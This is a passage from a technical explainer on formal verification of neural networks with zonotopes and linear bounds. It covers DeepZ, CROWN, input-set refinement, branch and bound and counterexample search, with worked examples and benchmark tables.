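For tanh between −1 and 1, this rule gives a slope of 0.42, an error of ±0.34 and the exact output range, ±0.76. *RNN-Guard* (2023), which verifies recurrent networks, uses the slope of the chord, which is 0.76 here. This reduces the error to ±0.08 but widens the output range to ±0.84. Singh and colleagues prove that their enclosure has the least area among those that keep the output range exact. The chord's parallelogram does not keep it exact, but here it has about a quarter of the area and preserves much more of the dependence on the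 input. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, calls the design of such enclosures an art because it is hard to predict which will do well in practice.

### AI2 and DeepZ

*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018), the first zonotope verifier for neural networks, handled ReLU differently, by splitting it into two cases. It cut the zonotope where the neuron's input is zero, left the positive part unchanged, set the neuron's value to zero in the negative part, and then enclosed both parts in a new zonotope. This last step, called a join, is slow and adds a lot of slack.

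AI2 still scaled far beyond earlier tools, analysing convolutional networks, the standard architecture for images at the time, with up to 53,000 neurons. In one example, an attacker may brighten any of 84 pixels in a picture of the digit 8, which allows more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ different images. One zonotope contains them all, and AI2 proved in a single pass that the network classifies every one as an 8.

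Later the same year, Singh and colleagues replaced the join with the slope formula in a verifier called DeepZ. On a digit classifier with 610 hidden units, DeepZ was both faster and much more precise than AI2. In their headline result, DeepZ verified 97% of the properties for a network with 88,500 hidden units at a tolerance of 0.1, taking 133 seconds on average. That network had been trained with a method designed to make such proofs succeed. Even with this training, DeepZ verified only 50% of the properties for a colour-image network with 62,464 units at a tolerance of 0.006.

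Later verifiers have long surpassed these results. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), the DeepZ group's next system, RefineZono, passed its zonotope bounds to an exact solver whenever they were inconclusive, which made the method complete for small networks. Verifiers that combine quickly computed linear bounds with case splitting then became the strongest. Both Koller and colleagues and Athavale and colleagues still build on the DeepZ formula.

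### The linear bounds of CROWN and DeepPoly

Two rival methods drop the requirement that the upper and lower lines be parallel. Zhang, Weng and colleagues published CROWN in 2018, and Singh, Gehr and colleagues followed with DeepPoly in 2019. For an unstable neuron, both use

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line is the same chord as before. For the lower line, both methods originally chose α = 0 or α = 1, whichever leaves less area between the lines.

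Each neuron then has two lines and two numerical bounds, and no generators. The program bounds an output by working backwards from it, which is called back-substitution. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) gives the procedure in a few lines of code. For a lower bound, the program writes the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. It replaces each neuron with a positive weight by its lower line, and each neuron with a negative weight by its upper line. The result is a weighted sum of neurons one layer earlier. The program repeats this until only the network's inputs are left, then substitutes the input values from the box that make the sum smallest. For an upper bound, it swaps the two lines and uses the input values that make the sum largest.

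To find an upper bound on y₁ + y₂ in the running example, back-substitution replaces y₂ with ½h₂ + ½. This gives h₁ + ½h₂ + ½, which equals 1.5 + ¾β₁ − ¼β₂. Its maximum is 2.5, the same as the zonotope's. For y₂ alone, the line with α = 0 gives a lower bound of 0, while the zonotope gives −½.

A zonotope can also be the tighter of the two. Let z lie between −1 and 1, and let the output be ReLU(z) − ½ReLU(z + 1), whose true range is −½ to 0. The second ReLU is stable and equals z + 1. The zonotope calculation is

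½z + [0, ½] − ½z − ½ = [−½, 0],

which is exact. Back-substitution with α = 0 leaves −½z − ½, which can be as low as −1, and α = 1 leaves ½z − ½, which can also be as low as −1. Only α = ½ gives the right answer.

The best α therefore depends on the inequality being checked. Jordan and colleagues prove that if α equals u/(u − l) at every unstable neuron, the backward method gives exactly the same range for each neuron as DeepZ. For computing these ranges, a zonotope is therefore equivalent to linear bounds with one fixed choice of α. Later versions of CROWN search for the best α separately for each inequality. Given the same bounds on the hidden neurons, a search that starts from the zonotope's slopes can always do at least as well as the zonotope.

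A zonotope analysis needs only one forward pass. Back-substitution needs numerical bounds for every hidden layer before it can draw the lines there, so it has to go back to the input once for each layer, and the number of layer steps grows with the square of the depth. Singh and colleagues compared DeepZ with Fast-Lin, a backward method that uses the zonotope's slopes, and found that the two were equally precise but DeepZ was up to 2.5 times as fast. Linear bounds take less storage, because a zonotope's generator matrix grows with every unstable neuron. But once the pass is complete, the same zonotope can be tested against any number of inequalities, and it still expresses every output in terms of the input's coefficients.

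### What no single-neuron method can do

For one unstable neuron, the tightest convex enclosure is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its area is −ul/2, half that of the zonotope's parallelogram. CROWN and DeepPoly use two of the triangle's three sides at a time. A linear program can use all three sides for every neuron in the network at once, which makes it the most precise method of this kind, but slow.

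Even this linear program misses facts that involve two neurons together. Take x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1 and the output

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Its true maximum is 2. Each ReLU has an input between −2 and 2, so the upper side of its triangle is half the input plus 1. Adding the two sides gives x₁ + 2, which reaches 3. The zonotope also gives 3, and so does CROWN for every choice of α, because α affects only the lower line. Reaching 3 would require both neurons to be above their true values at the same input, which the two separate triangles allow. Salman, Yang and colleagues named this limit the convex relaxation barrier in 2019.

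A verifier can get past this limit either by splitting an unstable neuron into its on and off cases or by enclosing several neurons jointly. Jordan and colleagues do the second in ZonoDual, which groups neurons into pairs and keeps a two-dimensional zonotope for each. They show that optimising exactly over a full zonotope followed by ReLUs is NP-hard, but that for a pair with m generators, listing all the points that could be optimal takes only about m log m steps.

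They report the following results for a small digit classifier with 5 layers of 100 neurons each (labelled 5 × 100), using a tolerance of 0.026.

| Method | How it treats neurons | Verified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN | one at a time | 16.0% | 1 s |
| ZonoDual | in small groups | 28.5% | 24 s |
| PRIMA | in small groups | 51.0% | 159 s |
| β-CROWN | one at a time, with splitting | 69.9% | 102 s |

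Jordan and colleagues copied every row except their own from another paper, so the times come from different machines. The differences in the share of verified images are still large, and splitting gained more than joint enclosures did. ZonoDual's speed also depends on the task. On a deeper network with 5,196 neurons, it took 10.9 seconds to bound the output alone, while the linear program took 4.8. When the methods first tightened the bounds of every hidden neuron, ZonoDual took 52 seconds and the linear program took 2,132.

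### Products and softmax

Transformers, the networks behind language models, contain operations that act on several values at once. An attention layer scores each word against every other word by summing products of two numbers that both depend on the input. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer then multiplies these weights by other values that also depend on the input.

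Multiplying two affine forms gives a constant, a linear part and a remainder:

(a₀ + Σaᵢβᵢ)(b₀ + Σbᵢβᵢ) = a₀b₀ + Σ(a₀bᵢ + b₀aᵢ)βᵢ + (Σaᵢβᵢ)(Σbᵢβᵢ).

The constant and the linear part already fit the zonotope. The remainder's absolute value is at most (Σ|aᵢ|)(Σ|bᵢ|), so a new generator of that length covers it. The earlier example x(10 − x), with x between 3 and 5, has a true range of [21, 25], a fifth as wide as the interval result. Writing x = 4 + β gives 24 + 2β − β². Bounding β² by [−1, 1] gives [21, 27]. Because a square is never negative, we can use [0, 1] instead, which narrows the range to [21, 26].

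The remainder is a product of two widths, so it quadruples when the perturbation doubles, whereas a ReLU error roughly doubles. Proofs about attention layers therefore work best for very small perturbations. *RNN-Guard* notes a similar problem in some recurrent networks, which multiply a sigmoid by a tanh.

Softmax gives word i the weight exp(sᵢ)/Σⱼexp(sⱼ), where the s values are the scores. Dividing through by exp(sᵢ) turns this into

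1/Σⱼ exp(sⱼ − sᵢ),

which suits zonotopes better. Shared coefficients cancel in the differences, so if a perturbation raises all the scores equally, the enclosure doesn't widen at all. The verifier then needs enclosures only for the exponential and for 1/x.

Enclosing the exponential between lines parallel to its chord can give a negative lower bound. For an exponent between −1 and 1, the chord has slope 1.18, and the parallel line that touches the curve from below falls to −0.19 at the left end. Six such terms can make the lower bound of the sum negative even though one term of the sum is always exactly 1, and 1/x has no finite enclosure on a range that includes zero. To keep the lower line positive, the slope has to stay below exp(l + 1), where l is the lower end of the exponent's range. That limit is 1 in this case, and the smaller slope widens the error interval.

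### How far language-model proofs have got

In *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2026) verify complete but small transformer classifiers that they trained themselves. One task is to predict from a sentence of census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The verifier must prove that the prediction stays the same when one gendered word replaces another. A language model represents each word as a vector, called an embedding, and the input set allows every coordinate of every word's embedding to change by up to ε. The verifier searches for the largest ε at which the proof succeeds. A sentence passes if this ε exceeds 0.0003, the largest distance that Chen and colleagues measured among the relevant gendered words.

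A model with eight transformer blocks passed on 90% of 50 sentences. A ten-block model with the same 88% accuracy passed on 12%. In a second task, detecting toxic comments, a three-block model passed on 50%. A failed proof can mean that the model is biased or that the enclosure is too loose, and Chen and colleagues don't distinguish between the two. Accumulated looseness is a plausible cause of the steep drop between eight and ten blocks.

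The 90% also needs qualifying. The distance of 0.0003 is so small because Chen and colleagues first trained the embeddings to place gendered words almost at the same point, so the certificate covers a model whose inputs barely distinguish those words. They also describe the 50 sentences both as held out from training and as drawn from the training set, so it is unclear whether the result holds for new text.

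*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies real language models, mainly GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and 12 blocks. Researchers often interpret a block through a substitute network, which reproduces the block's values using features that people can read. Ladner and Althoff bound how far the substitute can differ from the original block when synonyms replace words in the sentence, but they don't verify the model's output.

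The substitute has 24,576 hidden neurons, while the block's values have 768 coordinates, so a full zonotope would be very large. But the substitute has only one activation layer, and for a box-shaped input, interval arithmetic gives exact bounds on the values entering that layer. The verifier can use these bounds to set all the slopes, then multiply the two weight matrices into one without building the full zonotope. This reduces time and memory by a factor of 32. A typical check takes 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

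At layer 1, the proofs show that one kind of substitute typically stays within 1 of the original in every coordinate. The synonyms change the original's own values by about as much. The gap widens in later layers. Loose enclosures can't fully explain this, because deliberate attacks also find larger differences there. Ladner and Althoff report similar checks on four other models, the largest with 2.6 billion parameters.

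These proofs each cover only one block. Each block's input set is built from values sampled at that block, because an enclosure carried through the attention layers from the start often becomes too loose to be useful. To prove a property of the whole model, each block's output set would have to fit inside the next block's input set, and at layer 6 of GPT-2 the input sets are still about five times too small. Tighter enclosures alone wouldn't give a general robustness proof for GPT-2, because its next-word prediction changes for 21% of sentences when one word is replaced by a synonym.

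## Using the shared latent space to discard safe inputs

When an enclosure touches the unsafe set, the verdict for the whole input set is "unknown", but the same calculation may already prove that many of the inputs are safe. The output zonotope is a formula that still contains the input's coefficients. For some values of those coefficients, no error the formula allows could bring the output into the unsafe set. Koller and colleagues discard the corresponding inputs and analyse the rest again. The smaller input set narrows the neurons' ranges, which reduces the approximation errors, so the second enclosure may avoid the unsafe set.

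### The coefficients that inputs and outputs share

Suppose the input zonotope has q₀ generators. A linear layer changes the columns of the generator matrix but keeps them in order. An activation layer rescales the rows and appends new columns on the right. The first q₀ columns of the output's generator matrix G_y therefore still belong to the input's coefficients, and the remaining columns belong to approximation errors. Call the two blocks G_in and G_err, the input's coefficients β and the error coefficients η. Then

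x = c_x + G_xβ

y = c_y + G_inβ + G_errη.

To work backwards, we need to be able to write Φ(x) with the same β as x, not just know that Φ(x) lies somewhere in the output zonotope. Linear layers allow this because they are exact. At an activation layer, suppose a neuron has true input z and slope m. The difference f(z) − mz lies in the error interval, so some value of the new coefficient between −1 and 1 makes the formula give exactly f(z). Choosing every error coefficient this way gives the true value at every layer up to the output, without changing β. A box assigns exactly one β to each input, while other zonotopes may assign several, and the argument works for each.

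Kochdumper, Schürmann and Althoff (2019), in *Utilizing Dependencies to Obtain Subsets of Reachable Sets*, call this property dependency preservation. They prove that a chain of operations has it whenever each operation does. Some ways of describing a set lack this property. Suppose we describe points in the interval from −1 to 3 as weighted averages of its two ends, so that the point 2 has weights ¼ and ¾. The function 2z² maps the interval to the range from 0 to 18. Applying the same weights to the new ends gives 13.5, but the true value is 8, so the weights no longer identify the point. With zonotopes, the coefficients still identify the point after a linear map and after the verifier adds an error interval. Kochdumper and colleagues use this property forwards. Once they have computed the reachable set for a large set of starting states, they substitute narrower coefficient ranges to get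 the reachable set for a smaller one almost instantly.

In machine learning, "latent space" usually means a compressed description of data that a model has learned. Here the latent space is a cube, which Koller and colleagues call an artifact of passing sets through a network. It isn't learned, and it has more dimensions than the input. For example, the digit classifier takes 784 pixels and ends up with 1,984 coefficients. For a box around an image, the first 784 coordinates are the pixel values, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

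The idea of separating input coefficients from later ones comes from program analysis. Goubault and Putot (2009), in *A Zonotopic Framework for Functional Abstractions*, consider a program that takes x between −1 and 1 and returns y = x + 1 if x is at least 0, and y = x − 1 otherwise. One enclosure of the pairs (x, y) is x = β₁, y = β₁ + η₁. A second zonotope, built from two new coefficients, fits inside the first and has half its area, but its coefficients have no link to the input, as with boxing in order reduction.

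Suppose we want to know which inputs can produce y ≥ 1.5. With the first zonotope, β₁ + η₁ ≥ 1.5 and η₁ ≤ 1 imply β₁ ≥ 0.5, which is exactly right. The second zonotope's formula for y doesn't contain β₁, so the condition rules out no inputs.

### The condition on the inputs

In the running example, the first output is y₁ = 1 + ½β₁ − ½β₂, with no error coefficient because its neuron is stable. If the property forbids y₁ ≥ 1.5, an input is unsafe exactly when β₁ − β₂ ≥ 1. Each input coordinate is the matching coefficient divided by √2, so substitution turns this into a condition on the inputs, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.707.

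Error coefficients normally appear too, and the general result has to allow for them. Let the unsafe set be {y : Ay ≤ b}, and define

C = A G_in

d = b − A c_y + |A G_err| **1**,

where |·| takes the absolute value of each entry and **1** is a column of ones, so the last term adds up the absolute values in each row. The result is that every unsafe input satisfies

Cβ ≤ d.

To prove it, take any unsafe input x and its coefficients β. There is an η, with entries between −1 and 1, such that Φ(x) = c_y + G_inβ + G_errη. Because this output is unsafe,

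A c_y + Cβ + A G_errη ≤ b,

and moving terms to the right gives

Cβ ≤ b − A c_y − A G_errη.

We don't know η, but each of its entries lies between −1 and 1, so no entry of −A G_err η can exceed the sum of the absolute values in the matching row of A G_err. Replacing the last term with these sums gives d, which is at least as large as the original right-hand side in every entry.

An input that satisfies Cβ ≤ d may still be safe, because this only means that each row's inequality holds for some choice of errors, possibly a different choice for each row.

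Leaving out the error term would make the verifier unsound. Suppose the property forbids y₂ ≥ 0.9 in the running example, where y₂ = ¼ + ¼β₁ + ¼β₂ + ¼β₃ and β₃ is the error coefficient. The input with β₁ = β₂ = 1 has y₂ = 1, so the network is unsafe. Without β₃, the condition would be β₁ + β₂ ≥ 2.6, which no point of the cube satisfies, so the verifier would discard every input and return "verified". With the error term, the condition is β₁ + β₂ ≥ 1.6. The unsafe inputs have β₁ + β₂ ≥ 1.8, so the cut keeps all of them and a thin strip of safe ones.

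Each row of Cβ ≤ d compares a lower bound on one output quantity, linear in the input, with the limit that makes the output unsafe. CROWN also computes such bounds, and *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses them to cut the input box in the same way. A verifier can make this cut without zonotopes, but with them it gets the whole matrix C from a single forward pass.

### Why a verdict on the smaller set is enough

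Every input that violates Cβ ≤ d is safe, by the result above. So if the verifier proves the refined set safe, the original set is also safe, and any counterexample it finds in the refined set also belongs to the original set.

The same reasoning applies to any set that contains the refined set and lies inside the original input set. A verifier can therefore replace the refined set with a simpler shape, such as a box, without affecting soundness. The simpler shape must stay inside the original input set, because a counterexample outside that set would not disprove the property.

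After a refinement, the output zonotope is guaranteed to contain every unsafe output but not every output, so its range no longer bounds what the network can produce on the original input set. Each refinement is also valid only for the unsafe set used to compute it. In a ten-class digit classifier, an input that cannot be mistaken for a 3 may still be mistaken for an 8. The verifier must therefore either refine nine separate copies of the input set, one for each wrong class, or discard only the inputs that are ruled out for all nine.

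### Solving for one coefficient at a time

The refined set is a constrained zonotope, whose coefficients must also satisfy some linear inequalities. Its slanted sides make it awkward to pass through the network again, so Koller and colleagues enclose the permitted coefficients in a box. Finding the exact box takes two linear programs per dimension, one for each limit. Because these run poorly on a graphics card, Koller and colleagues use a quicker rule based on Fourier–Motzkin elimination, a method for eliminating variables from inequalities.

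Take one row of the condition,

C₁β₁ + C₂β₂ + … + C_qβ_q ≤ d,

and suppose that each coefficient βₖ currently lies between lₖ and uₖ. To bound βⱼ, move all the other terms to the right. Their sum is smallest when each βₖ with a positive Cₖ is at its lower limit and each one with a negative Cₖ is at its upper limit. Call this smallest sum sⱼ. Then

Cⱼβⱼ ≤ d − sⱼ.

If Cⱼ is positive, dividing by it gives the upper limit βⱼ ≤ (d − sⱼ)/Cⱼ. If Cⱼ is negative, the division reverses the inequality and gives the lower limit βⱼ ≥ (d − sⱼ)/Cⱼ. If Cⱼ is zero, the row gives no limit on βⱼ. The verifier repeats this for every row and every coefficient, then keeps the tightest of the old and new limits.

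A new zonotope describes the resulting box. If βⱼ now runs from lⱼ to uⱼ, the centre moves by (lⱼ + uⱼ)/2 times generator j, and generator j is multiplied by (uⱼ − lⱼ)/2. The new coefficients again run from −1 to 1, and their number does not increase. The verifier passes this zonotope through the network to get a new enclosure, a new C and a new d.

Zhou and colleagues derive the same rule and prove that for a single inequality it gives the smallest possible box in one pass. Applying it again changes nothing, because each cut moves an end of a range that the other cuts don't use. Repetition can help when there are several inequalities. Suppose β₁ + β₂ ≤ −1 and β₃ ≤ β₁. In the first round, both start from the full cube. The first inequality gives β₁ ≤ 0 and β₂ ≤ 0, but the second doesn't tighten any range, because β₁ could still be 1. In the next round, β₁ is at most 0, so the second inequality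 gives β₃ ≤ 0. Koller and colleagues allow up to four rounds for each enclosure, and up to eight enclosures before their program moves on.

The rule sometimes gives a coefficient a lower limit above its upper limit. No coefficients then satisfy all the rows, so the property is proved. This happens in the earlier example of the line segment of points (t, t), where testing y₁ ≥ 0.5 and y₂ ≤ −0.5 separately gave no proof. Both outputs equal the same coefficient, so the two rows require it to be at least 0.5 and at most −0.5, which is impossible.

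The rule can still miss cuts that a linear program would find. Adding the inequalities β₁ + β₂ ≤ 0 and β₁ − β₂ ≤ 0 shows that β₁ is at most 0. But each inequality alone permits β₁ = 1, so the rule cuts nothing, no matter how many times it runs.

To measure how much is lost in practice, Koller and colleagues compared the rule with exact linear programs on 45 ACAS Xu instances. They removed the time limit because no instance finished within it when using exact bounds. Both versions verified all 45 instances.

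| Bounds on the coefficients | Average time | Longest time | Average subproblems | Most subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coefficient at a time | 1.0 s | 1.9 s | 277.6 | 1,051 |
| Exact linear programs | 823.3 s | 3,088.1 s | 277.0 | 1,045 |

A subproblem is one piece of the input set that the verifier has to settle. Exact bounds reduced the number of subproblems by less than 1 in 400 and took about 800 times as long.

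This was an easy test for the quick rule, however. All 45 instances concern the first ACAS Xu property, which sets an upper limit on the score of a single advisory. Its unsafe set is defined by one inequality, and for one inequality the quick rule already gives the smallest box. The small remaining difference presumably comes from inequalities that the program adds when it splits on a ReLU neuron. The networks also have only five inputs. The result leaves little doubt that the quick rule is faster, but it doesn't show how much tightness the rule loses when an unsafe set has several inequalities, as in the third ACAS Xu property.

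A verifier can also keep the slanted cut and bound each hidden neuron under it, which Zhou and colleagues call complete clipping. With one inequality, this means finding the largest or smallest value of a linear formula over a box cut by one plane. They reduce this to choosing one number, the penalty for violating the inequality. With n inputs, the best penalty is one of at most n known values, and sorting them finds it in about n log n steps. With several inequalities, they adjust one penalty at a time. The resulting bounds are tighter than those from a smaller box, but the verifier has to repeat the search for each neuron whose bounds it wants to tighten, whereas shrinking the box once tightens the bounds for all of them.

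### A proof without a split

Let the property in the running example forbid y₂ ≤ −¼. The property holds, because ReLU never returns a negative number, but the enclosure allows y₂ to fall to −½, so the first verdict is "unknown". Here A = (0, 1) and b = −¼. The centre of y₂ is ¼, its input coefficients each have weight ¼, and so does its error coefficient. This gives

C = (¼, ¼) and d = −¼ − ¼ + ¼ = −¼,

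so an unsafe input must satisfy β₁ + β₂ ≤ −1.

Since β₂ is at least −1, β₁ can be at most 0, and the same holds for β₂ by symmetry. The inequality leaves an eighth of the input square. The box around that region, with both coefficients between −1 and 0, covers a quarter of the square.

On the second pass, h₂ = ½β₁ + ½β₂ lies between −1 and 0. The neuron is now off for every remaining input, so y₂ is 0, with no error term. Since 0 is greater than −¼, the enclosure does not intersect the unsafe set. This proves the property for the whole original square without splitting the neuron into its on and off cases.

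A verifier that also kept plain interval bounds would have proved this immediately. The earlier property that forbids y₁ + y₂ ≥ 2.25 is a better test because neither interval bounds nor the initial zonotope can prove it. One refinement proves it by lowering the zonotope's maximum for the sum from 2.5 to 2.125. The next table shows the passes for a property with a much smaller margin, which forbids sums of 2.05 or more.

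| Pass | β₁ | β₂ | Share of inputs left | Range of h₂ | Highest y₁ + y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 100% | −1 to 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 to 1 | −1 to 0.8 | 27% | −0.3 to 0.9 | 2.225 |
| 3 | 0.8 to 1 | −1 to 0.4 | 7% | −0.1 to 0.7 | 2.088 |
| 4 | 0.96 to 1 | −1 to −0.4 | 0.6% | −0.02 to 0.3 | 2.019 |

The fourth pass gives a maximum below 2.05 and completes the proof. The neuron is still unstable at that point, so refinement can succeed without settling whether each neuron is on or off, as long as it makes the error small enough. In every row, the highest sum exceeds the true maximum of 2 by exactly the width of the error interval for h₂, which falls from 0.5 to 0.019.

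Narrowing the range of h₂ reduces the error, which lowers d. A lower d lets the verifier discard more inputs, which narrows the range of h₂ again. Each round requires another pass through the network, but the verifier only ever handles one input set, whereas splitting at every round would double the number of sets each time.

### When refinement stalls

The cycle needs a first cut to start it. For a single inequality a·y ≤ b, let o be the depth of the overlap, meaning the distance by which the smallest value of a·y over the enclosure falls below b. Starting from the full cube, the bounding rule gives coefficient j a new range of length

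o/|Cⱼ|,

provided that this is less than the old length of 2. Otherwise the range stays as it was. In the first pass of the table, the overlap is 2.5 − 2.05 = 0.45, and the weights of β₁ and β₂ are 0.75 and 0.25. The new lengths are therefore 0.6 and 1.8.

Refinement helps least when the enclosure is loosest, because approximation errors appear in d and add directly to the overlap. A deep network with many unstable neurons can have errors so large that o exceeds 2|Cⱼ| for every coefficient. The box then stays the same, so the next pass repeats the same calculation. If the errors are larger still, even the slanted inequality is true throughout the cube and removes no inputs.

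The box is harder to shrink when the input has many dimensions, even if the errors are modest. Suppose an image's 784 pixels have equal weights in the inequality, and the weights sum to S. A pixel's range shrinks only if the overlap is less than 2S/784, about a quarter of one per cent of S. At an overlap of S, the inequality removes half of the cube, but the smallest box containing the other half is still the whole cube. Equal weights are the worst case. Trained networks usually depend on some pixels far more than others, and those pixels can still lose part of their range.

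A program from Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot (2010), in *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection*, shows both the progress and the stall. The program takes x between 0 and 10, computes y = x² − x, and does something different depending on whether y is negative. To analyse each branch, Ghorbal and colleagues want to know which inputs can reach it. They write x = 5 + 5β₁ and enclose the square, which gives

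y = 32.5 + 45β₁ + 12.5η.

In the branch where y ≤ 0, the error coefficient can contribute at most 12.5, so 45β₁ ≤ −20. This gives β₁ ≤ −0.444, so x is at most 2.78, while the correct limit is 1. Koller and colleagues make the same cut, but Ghorbal and colleagues use it to narrow the values inside a branch and don't enclose the square again.

If we do go back, the range from 0 to 2.78 gives a new enclosure of x² − x and a new limit of 1.09. Most of the remaining excess has gone after one more pass. On the range from 0 to 1.09, however, the formula becomes roughly

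y = −0.10 + 0.05β₁ + 0.15η.

Over this range, x² − x falls and then rises back to nearly the same height, so the best straight line through it is almost flat. The weight on the input is now a third of the weight on the error. The condition y ≤ 0 holds for every β₁ between −1 and 1 once we allow for the error, and the limit stays at 1.09 however often we repeat the calculation.

Refinement also cannot prove safety when some inputs are unsafe, because it never discards those inputs. But it can leave a much smaller region to search for a counterexample. In the running example with y₁ ≥ 1.5 forbidden, one refinement leaves β₁ between 0 and 1 and β₂ between −1 and 0. This is the smallest box that contains all the unsafe inputs, so further refinement doesn't shrink it.

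A curved set of inputs causes the same difficulty, because no single box fits it closely. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) need to find all the inputs at which a network's output is zero. The network acts as a barrier between the safe and unsafe states of a physical system. Its output must be positive on all unsafe states and no greater than zero on all starting states. Wherever the output is zero, it must be decreasing as the system moves, so that no trajectory can cross into the unsafe region.

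They treat "equal to zero" as two inequalities, y ≤ 0 and −y ≤ 0, and apply the result of Koller and colleagues to both. An input can give zero only if

|c_y + G_inβ| ≤ |G_err| **1**,

which describes a band between two parallel planes, with a width set by the approximation errors. The zero set may be a winding curve, and a straight band around the whole of it would be wide. Kranzlmüller and colleagues therefore divide the state space into pieces, compute a band for each piece, and discard any piece that cannot contain a zero. In their two-dimensional illustration, four rounds of dividing and cutting leave a narrow chain of zonotopes along the curve.

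## Splitting, searching for counterexamples and running the whole procedure

Refinement can stall, and it cannot show on its own that a network is unsafe. Koller and colleagues therefore run it inside branch and bound, which divides an undecided input set into smaller ones and analyses each separately. Approximation errors are smaller on smaller sets, so dividing a set can restart a stalled refinement. The program also searches for a counterexample in every set it fails to prove safe.

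### The loop

The program keeps a queue of undecided boxes. For an unsafe set {y : Ay ≤ b}, where Aᵢ is row i of A, the procedure is as follows.

1. Put the input box in the queue.
2. If the queue is empty, return "verified". If time has run out, return "unknown". Otherwise take the next box, with lower limits l and upper limits u.
3. Build the zonotope with centre c_x = (l + u)/2 and generators G_x = diag((u − l)/2), and pass it through the network. This gives an output centre c_y, the input's columns G_in and the error columns G_err.
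4. For each row, subtract the sum of the absolute values of Aᵢ[G_in G_err] from Aᵢc_y. If the result exceeds bᵢ for any row, the box is safe, so drop it and return to step 2.
5. For each row, set β = −sign(AᵢG_in) and x = c_x + G_xβ, and run the network on x. If the output satisfies every row of Ay ≤ b, return "falsified" with x as the counterexample.
6. Split the box in two, either by halving one input dimension or by separating the inputs that turn one ReLU neuron on from those that turn it off.
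7. Refine each part. Enclose its outputs, compute the condition Cβ ≤ d, shrink the box, and repeat up to eight times. Drop the part if no coefficients satisfy the condition.
8. Add the remaining boxes to the queue and return to step 2.

The procedure splits before it refines so that each part benefits from its own smaller errors. In an earlier version of the method, Koller and colleagues refined and split in a single step, and they split only input dimensions.

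The order in which the program takes boxes from the queue matters when the network is unsafe, because the run ends as soon as one box yields a counterexample. If there is no time limit, the order does not change the work needed for a "verified" result, since the program must settle every box.

### Trying the worst corner

Step 5 reuses the enclosure to guess the most dangerous input. On row i, the output zonotope gives

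Aᵢy = Aᵢc_y + AᵢG_inβ + AᵢG_errη,

and an output is unsafe when this is small enough. The middle term is smallest when each coefficient is 1 or −1, with the opposite sign to its weight. That choice is a corner of the coefficient cube, and it corresponds to one particular input. The search leaves out η because the input determines the error coefficients.

Suppose the property in the running example forbids y₁ ≥ 3/2. The forbidden region, written as Ay ≤ b, is −y₁ ≤ −3/2, so A = (−1, 0). Since y₁ = 1 + ½β₁ − ½β₂, the weights AG_in are (−½, ½), and the corner is β = (1, −1), which gives the input x = (0.707, −0.707). Running the network on this input gives y₁ = 2 and y₂ = 0, which violates the property, so the program returns "falsified" without splitting.

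Koller and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, as β = sign(AᵢG_y), in both the May 2025 preprint and the version published in 2026. With their definition of the unsafe set, that formula gives the corner furthest from a violation. In the example it returns β = (−1, 1), where y₁ = 0. Their program found counterexamples to hundreds of properties, so the error is probably only in the text, but anyone who implements the formula as printed will search in the wrong direction.

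If every neuron is stable on a box, the output is an exact linear function of the input there. If the unsafe set also has only one row, either step 4 proves the box safe or the corner is a counterexample. With several rows, the program tries one corner per row, but each corner may satisfy its own row's inequality and violate another.

The usual quick attack is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2015. It computes the gradient of the output at the centre of the box and moves every input coordinate as far as allowed in the direction the gradient indicates. This also leads to a corner of the box, but the choice of corner depends only on the gradient at the centre. Suppose y = ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between −1 and 1, and the property forbids y ≥ 0.4. At the centre the neuron is off, so the gradient is 0 and gives the attack no direction. The zonotope's line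 for this neuron has slope 0.25, which points to x = 1, where y = 0.5 violates the property.

Koller and colleagues compared the two on safeNLP, a benchmark of 1,080 properties for a small network that classifies sentences from 30 numbers. Within the first 50 iterations, the corner search falsified 647 properties, about two and a half times the gradient method's 257. (They describe this as 60.3% more, but that figure is the difference as a share of 647.) In the preprint, they also tried running the network on just a centre point, which falsified 176 properties, against 274 for the gradient method and 621 for the corner search.

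However, the gradient method takes only one step, so it is a weak baseline. Projected gradient descent takes many steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Ladner and colleagues list at least two entries in the 2026 competition that use it, but Koller and colleagues did not compare their search with it. The main advantage of the corner search is that it needs little computation. Step 4 has already computed the weights, so trying a new candidate takes little more than one run of the network, and the program can try one for every box.

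A rounding error can push a corner of the original box just outside it. The 2026 competition accepts a counterexample only if its input meets the specification exactly, so an implementation should clip each candidate to the original limits before running the network on it.

### Halving an input or splitting a neuron

Halving an input dimension is simple and works with any activation function. Both halves are boxes, so the program can represent them exactly by storing only their limits, and a smaller box can narrow the ranges of many neurons at once. However, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of dimensions halved. Halving every input once gives 2⁵ = 32 boxes for an ACAS Xu network, but about 10²³⁶ for an image of 784 pixels.

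Splitting a neuron at 0 removes all of its approximation error, however many inputs the network has. The amount of work then depends on how many unstable neurons matter for the property.

The running example shows how large the difference can be. We use a property that forbids y₁ + y₂ ≥ 2.05 and switch refinement off, because refinement can prove this property without a split. The true maximum of the sum is 2, but the first enclosure allows 2.5. If we split h₂ at 0, the sum is 1 + β₁ where the neuron is on and 1 + ½β₁ − ½β₂ where it is off. Neither exceeds 2, so the proof needs three subproblems, counting the original.

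If we halve β₁ instead, the part with smaller values of β₁ is safe at once, but the other part still allows a maximum of 2.33. Halving the remaining part four more times lowers this maximum to 2.2, 2.11, 2.06 and then 2.03. The proof takes five halvings and 11 subproblems because the error shrinks only gradually near the input where the true sum reaches 2.

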